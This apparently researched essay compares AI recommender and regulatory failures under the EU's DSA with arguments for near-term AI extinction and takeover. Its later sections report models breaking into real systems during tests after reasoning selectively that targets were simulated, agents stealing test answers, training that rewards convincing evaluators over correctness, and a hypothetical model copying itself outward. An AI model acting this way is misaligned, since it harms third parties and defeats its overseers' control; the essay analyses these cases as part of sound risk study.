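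The case against TikTok is closer to the mismatches in feeds. In preliminary findings on 6 November, the Commission said TikTok had not adequately assessed the risk that its algorithm repeatedly shows people material about sadness or body image. Qazinform's *TikTok faces EU scrutiny over harmful ‘rabbit hole’ recommendations* reports that the algorithm puts viewing time ahead of users' requests to see less of something, even when they press the "not interested" button. The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal and test the algorithm regularly. TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate", according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*.

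The Commission has also criticized Meta's assessments. It called the one on children under 13 "incomplete and arbitrary", as Sarah K notes in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026), written for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. On 3 December the Commission published preliminary findings on Meta's handling of scam advertisements, which had been shown billions of times in the EU. Meta disputes the findings about children and can still contest those about scam advertisements.

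Researchers' access to data has improved more slowly than one would expect from the law. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for restricting access to public data. Marsh and Seiling point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (2026) that the access X offered researchers matched a commercial package anyone could buy for $5,000 a month. Two months before the fine, the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made access too difficult. Meta disagreed, and TikTok said the duty to provide access conflicted with EU privacy law, according to Castanet's *EU accuses Meta and TikTok of breaching transparency rules*.

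Access to non-public data could help more, but the research must concern risks in the EU, so the studies of American users of X would not have qualified. Data also can't replace an experiment. To find out what a ranking does to people, somebody has to assign it to them at random, which the company can do far more easily than anyone else.

The Commission did not publish its decision against X, which became public in January 2026 only because a committee of the US House of Representatives released it. Alaphilippe (2026) reports in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* that the Commission said publication might make companies less willing to cooperate. This may be true, but withholding the decision also prevents outside researchers from checking the evidence or learning which methods revealed the problem.

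### Do companies correct themselves well enough?

In the companies' defense, they have the data and can act within hours. No regulator could have reversed the ChatGPT update in five days. The Commission opened its TikTok case in February 2024 and has still not reached a final decision, and the algorithm may have changed many times since. Some companies have also accepted losses, as YouTube did when it added watch time to its ranking. The table may also make companies look worse than they are, because mismatches they fix before anyone else notices never become well-known cases.

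Critics reply that companies act quickly when a fault hurts them or costs little to fix. Facebook, for example, adjusted its formula sooner where it was losing users than where it was only spreading worse posts. The table also omits both quiet successes and harms that nobody has found, and we don't know which group is larger.

Research into harm can also create a legal risk. The US states that settled with Meta in August had accused it of concealing internal research on harms, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. Meta's lawyers might reasonably conclude that a company should act on such research, but other companies could conclude that it is safer not to do any. The Temu fine gives companies a reason to do the research, because the Commission punished Temu for failing to look for harm. But the €200 million fine is small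 compared with the more than €12 billion that Meta could in theory have to pay under the same law.

Companies seem able to detect sudden faults and faults that drive users away, and they often correct these without being forced to. The evidence gives much less reason to rely on them for harms that develop slowly, fall on people who are not their customers, or come with higher engagement. Outsiders with good data have done better at finding some of these harms, but they usually can't make a company change. The independent auditor in Meta's settlement and the EU's rules on non-public data may give outsiders more influence, though both are too new to have shown results.

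## How these risks compare with the arguments for near-term extinction

People who expect AI to cause human extinction within years have in mind systems that plan, act alone for long periods and resist correction. The systems in the seven cases had no plans of their own, and a hiring model does not resist being switched off. Kasirzadeh calls the near-term extinction view the decisive hypothesis because the catastrophe would be a single abrupt event, unlike the slow build-up in her own accumulative hypothesis.

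### The argument in four premises

1. AI systems far more capable than people arrive soon.
2. Their goals differ from ours.
3. They gain the means to act on those goals.
4. People cannot stop them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute defend an uncompromising version of the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their case for the second premise starts with how AI is made. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a modern system's behaviour scores well, rather than writing down its goals, so what it ends up pursuing may be only loosely related to the score. They compare this with evolution, which gave our ancestors a taste for sweet things because sugar supplied energy. Humans later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Anyone watching our ancestors eat honey would have concluded that they were after energy,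 and good behaviour in training could mislead developers in the same way.

Kasirzadeh traces to Nick Bostrom two ideas about why an AI system with strange goals could be dangerous. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system can combine any level of intelligence with any goal, so greater intelligence will not automatically make it kinder. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. A system might therefore harm people without being hostile to them.

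Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the fourth premise with a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. Developers can practise on weak systems, but the first system able to escape their control is also the first real test of their methods on such a system, and they get no second attempt if the methods fail.

Bengio and colleagues are more cautious. They say that losing control would require a system with sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. That opportunity depends partly on people. A customer service chatbot has far fewer opportunities than a system that can rent computers and move money. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and some consider it implausible.

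Extinction also requires more than a loss of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that people live in many places and circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster might not kill everyone. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody could intervene, adapt or survive. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a superintelligence, a system far better than people at almost every mental task, would want the resources people need to live and would have reason to stop people from building a rival. That answer relies heavily on the first two premises.

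Informed people give such different odds partly because the argument has four premises, and moderate disagreements about each one compound into a large disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose someone assigns each premise the same probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. At 90% each, the chance that all four hold is about 66%. At 56% it is about 10%, and at 30% it is under 1%. This calculation covers only one route to extinction, and others would add to the total.

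### How soon

The first premise has the most measurable evidence. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then AI research, and each generation of systems builds a more capable one. In one of its endings, AI wipes out humanity by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, which summarizes reporting by The Guardian. The group presented this as one possibility among several and has repeatedly revised its dates.

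| When they forecast | What they expected |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Fully autonomous programming in 2027 |
| Around the start of 2026 | Autonomous programming in the early 2030s, superintelligence in 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated programming in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier dates than before |
| November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |

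The milestones for programming and AI research differ. Programming counts as automated when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. AI researchers count as superhuman when a company would rather rely entirely on them than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the leap from automated programming to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, not counting other things that might slow it down.

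The dates then moved earlier, partly because of new data and partly because of judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) relies on measurements of the longest programming tasks AI can complete, with length defined as the time a person would need. Kokotajlo had assumed that full automation would require success on tasks lasting three years. He reduced this to one year because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. By August the group acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that nobody knows which task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

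The November revision followed an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of their original scenario. All of them now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and at the lower end AI would be contributing much less.

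In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds that this milestone would arrive before 2029. The forecast has changed so much in three months that the year is uncertain, but the first premise no longer looks remote. The forecast does not cover the other three premises.

### Personal estimates

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly agreed with him. Fortune (2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Yet he considers current models low-risk, according to *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). These judgments are compatible because his extinction estimate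 concerns systems that companies may build over the decade.

Other researchers put the probability at 10%, 20% or sometimes far more, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). These are personal judgments. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued that such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy because there is no record of comparable events to check them against. That objection applies equally to very low estimates.

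Critics also say Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the power of their products to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would protect them from competitors, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Anthropic's warnings did not prevent it from selling shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. But a commercial motive doesn't explain Coxon's resignation, or the public statement about the risks Anthropic is taking that appeared the day before the sale. More than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed the statement (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

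The industry also disagrees about what to do. According to Semafor's *AI leaders back calls for US to pace tech development*, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a petition in which 1,224 AI workers asked for regulation to control the pace of development. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that superintelligence should not be restricted to a few institutions.

### The reply that AI is a normal technology

In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI may transform society, but expect this to take decades, as electricity did. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but hospitals, courts and factories then have to find uses for it, rewrite their procedures, train staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. These steps give people time to notice problems and adapt.

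The essay also challenges the second and third premises. A system has to perform reliably in less important decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. One that interpreted instructions so literally that it would cover the earth in factories to make more paper clips would fail at lesser tasks long before anyone gave it control of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor add that intelligence differs from power, and that society can limit what a system can do even if its goals are wrong.

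Evidence gathered since then partly supports them. Bengio and colleagues report that 18% of American businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with only 1.4% in construction and agriculture, and that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment. HotNews.ro quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, on the enormous inertia of the real world. Some hospitals also kept Epic's original sepsis model for years after its replacement came out, which shows that inertia can delay a correction as easily as a danger.

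Other figures point to faster change. Americans have taken up AI more quickly than they did the personal computer or the internet, and the share of US workers using it rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by mid-2025. Many of these workers may use it only occasionally, and Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with change in how people work. But once a service has hundreds of millions of users, a new model can reach them without further adoption. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached everyone using ChatGPT's default model within two days.

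Some reassuring assessments of AI capabilities are also out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but could not yet operate independently for as long as a loss of control would require. Anthropic's models were later found to have broken into other organizations' systems during test runs that lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The length of these runs weakens the case for relying on agents to fail at long tasks, though it does not show that they work reliably for that long.

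The larger gap in the reply is that the danger could start inside the AI companies. In "AI 2027", the crucial adoption happens there, and the companies can use AI for their own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to change their procedures. Slow diffusion elsewhere would then give little protection against the first premise. It could still help with the third, because a system confined to a company's computers has fewer means to act than one that already runs power grids and banks. But much depends on whether the company can keep it confined.

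### The break-ins during tests

Several AI companies learned in 2026 that this was harder than they had thought. Anthropic disclosed four incidents, three in July and one in September, in which its Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the models connected.

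At first the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described everything as simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that the models had been misaligned. They had interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly. In the most serious case, the investigators reran parts of the test with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

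Anthropic also found that the misbehaving models stuck to their assigned tasks, worked alone and did not try to hide what they had done. The company believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test systems had been properly isolated.

People worried about extinction see the incidents as evidence that a capable system can know or suspect that it is doing harm and carry on. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* treats them and a similar break-in by OpenAI's agents as a warning. In the OpenAI case, agents tried to steal a test's answers from another company. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, said the agents understood that this was not the intended solution but "just did not seem to care" (quoted in Brumfiel (2026), *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*). Anthropic's checks before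 release had not revealed misalignment this severe, which counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that dangerous systems will fail earlier tests.

Sceptics can describe the same incidents as ordinary security failures. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued that the OpenAI case was mainly a failure of containment, and that long-established security practices still determine the outcome (McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*). He extended the argument to Anthropic's incidents the day after the company first disclosed them, before it changed its explanation. The new explanation doesn't undermine his point about isolation, because Anthropic agrees with it.

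The incidents support part of the second premise, because the models' behaviour conflicted with what their developers wanted, but they don't show a model pursuing a secret aim of its own. A system that does whatever raises its chance of completing the task, and neglects what its instructions left out, has the same fault as a recommender that maximizes clicks. As for the fourth premise, people did regain control, but slowly. Anthropic didn't find one January 2026 incident until August.

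### The two risks side by side

| | Build-up of small mismatches | Abrupt takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed | Systems already in use, in large numbers | Systems that can outplan people and evade control |
| Speed | Years or decades | Fast once it begins, after years of development |
| Warning signs | Many, but hard to interpret | Incidents in tests, and possibly none from a system that hides its aims |
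| Reversibility | Usually possible, though often late | None if all the premises hold |
| Evidence so far | Strong for harm to many people, weak for harm to a whole society | Rapid progress and some reckless behaviour, but no system that people could not stop |

The main strength of the argument from build-up is that it requires less capable AI than the arguments for near-term extinction do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence. A parent who can't find out why the tax office wants €30,000 has lost control of part of their life, even though the system that selected their claim could only calculate a score. But Chin and colleagues also stress that control exists at different levels, and losing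 it at a lower level doesn't mean losing it at a higher one.

The argument that accumulated errors could cause a catastrophe is weakest in explaining why the damage would be permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) cites an analysis concluding that an irrecoverable collapse of civilization is possible but extremely unlikely. Under the decisive hypothesis, an intelligent opponent would prevent people from recovering. When institutions collapse because of accumulated errors, the survivors may face hunger and disorder, but no opponent is keeping them from rebuilding. Gradual disempowerment avoids this weakness, because an economy that no longer needs people could keep running and leave them without the means to regain control of it.

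Evidence is also easier to collect about small mismatches than about near-term extinction. Researchers can measure whether a feed changes opinions and then repeat the study, but nobody can observe a failed attempt to stop a superintelligence and learn from it. Critics see the lack of direct evidence as a reason to doubt the extinction argument, while Yudkowsky and Soares see it as a reason not to build a superintelligence.

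### Do today's proxy failures predict worse ones?

Both arguments begin with systems that pursue something slightly different from what people want, so the failures of current systems might show how stronger ones will behave. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which training AI systems on people's feedback made them better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often. The evaluators' judgment was a proxy, like the thumbs-up ratings that helped make ChatGPT flatter its users. Early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit such weaknesses in feedback.

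A second kind of failure can occur even when the measure used in training is sound. Researchers trained an AI agent in a video game to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had scored perfectly in training, and only moving the coin revealed that it had learned the wrong goal.

This supports a weak form of the second premise, that training often produces something other than what developers intended. The decisive hypothesis requires a stronger form, in which the system understands that its developers would object and works around them. YouTube's recommender did nothing to prevent the company from replacing clicks with watch time. Most of the failures in the seven cases were what Shah and colleagues call mistakes, because the systems did not know they were causing harm. The 2026 break-ins fall somewhere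 between mistakes and the stronger form. One model recognized that its target was a real company and assumed, without checking, that attacking it was allowed.

Stronger systems don't always behave worse, either. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the most serious incident in a simulation, the model involved took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Selective reasoning also generally became less common with each released model, perhaps because of changes in training. Anthropic cautions that simulated results may not carry over to the real world, and 30% is still high. But the trend suggests that developers can reduce such failures once they know about them, as they did with ChatGPT's answers to people in crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares are most pessimistic about whether that helps with a system that hides its failures.

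### Would weaker institutions make an abrupt catastrophe likelier?

Suppose a company discovers that its newest model has been copying itself to outside computers, and a government has one week to decide whether to order a shutdown. The government needs officials who can judge the evidence, company staff who tell them the truth, and a public that believes the explanation. If years of small failures have led to software replacing those officials and the public distrusting every announcement, the government may do nothing. The damage that Kasirzadeh fears could therefore make the fourth premise more likely to hold, even if that damage would never have caused a collapse by itself.

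Dependence on AI could also delay a shutdown. Hospitals in the sepsis study could not turn off Epic's model even for a research project. If most hospitals, banks and power companies ran on the same AI, switching it off could kill people, so a government would hesitate to do it until it was certain that it had to, and by then it might be too late.

The link is plausible, but the cases are only indirect evidence for it. In the Netherlands and Australia, officials withheld or played down legal warnings, and ministers acted late or not at all. Those failures of judgment and honesty would be disastrous in a one-week emergency. But AI did not cause them, and governments failed in similar ways long before they had software.

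If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, even an excellent government would lose to it once it existed. Strong institutions would therefore matter mainly before then, when governments decide whether and how fast companies may proceed. Public alarm may improve those decisions. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe a surge of attention to AI risk after Coxon's resignation, during which the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown, although President Trump dismissed such concerns.

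### Does routine delegation hand over control?

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever let superintelligent systems make decisions for them. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees have come to believe humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to such systems. Mills also cites a February interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said people will want AI to take over decisions that lives or safety depend on, though society will need time to adapt. On other occasions, Amodei has said there will be many decisions people should keep even if they make them less well than AI would.

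Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI also argued that people should keep control of their future. Anthropic told Mills that its CEO, Dario Amodei, has often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd", and said AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He distinguished AI governing society from AI completing a particular task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control for commercial and political advantage without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Castro suggests that the leaders may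 disagree less in practice than in their statements, since all their companies sell products that take over more and more human work.

Amodei's distinction is reasonable when applied to one task at a time. A city that lets AI set its bus timetable has not given up governing itself, because the council still decides what the buses are for and can restore the old timetable. Sienicki and Sienicki make the same point more generally, arguing that delegation alone does not disempower people as long as they keep the right to decide, a workable alternative, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

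The distinction becomes less clear when an official's decision depends on work that software has already done. Dutch officials decided every benefit claim themselves, but the risk model selected many of the claims they checked. If software also drafts the council's budget, summarizes residents' complaints and predicts the effect of each bus route, councillors may keep every formal power but rarely have grounds to disagree with the software. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a world in which finance, politics and science have become too complicated for any human to understand.

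Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can begin. First, people may stop checking. When 2,784 participants labelled data with AI suggestions in an experiment, they were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort. Second, people may lose the skill to check. After three months of working with AI support, doctors were about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it. Both findings come from narrow tasks, and the doctors might recover their skill with practice. The findings are relevant to Sienicki and Sienicki's second condition because returning to human judgment is a workable alternative only if some people still have the necessary skill.

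Routine delegation could also make an abrupt takeover easier. A power-seeking system would have less to seize if people had already given similar systems access to money, infrastructure and weapons. Companies and agencies could grant that access without ever deciding to let AI govern, through purchases that each made sense as a way to save money or keep up with a rival.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

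Researchers who study the two risks have often seen each other as competitors for attention. Kasirzadeh quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, as saying that the ethical concerns raised by the researcher Timnit Gebru were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Critics of extinction warnings reply that stories about future machines draw attention away from the people existing machines are already harming.

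Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested part of that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in the journal PNAS in 2025. In three experiments, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read different news headlines about AI. Some warned of catastrophe, and others described present problems such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. They then rated how much various risks worried them.

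The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it but did not reduce their worry about present harms, at least in the short term. Whichever headlines they read, people were on average more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, not the effect of months of coverage like that after Coxon's resignation. They also measured concern, and people can be concerned about several things at once. But a parliamentary committee with ten hearings a year, or a foundation with a fixed budget, has to choose, and a hearing on superintelligence may replace one on benefit fraud software. Some measures address both kinds of risk, however. An inspector authorized to examine a company's internal test results could look for a model that flatters its users as well as one that breaks out of its test environment.
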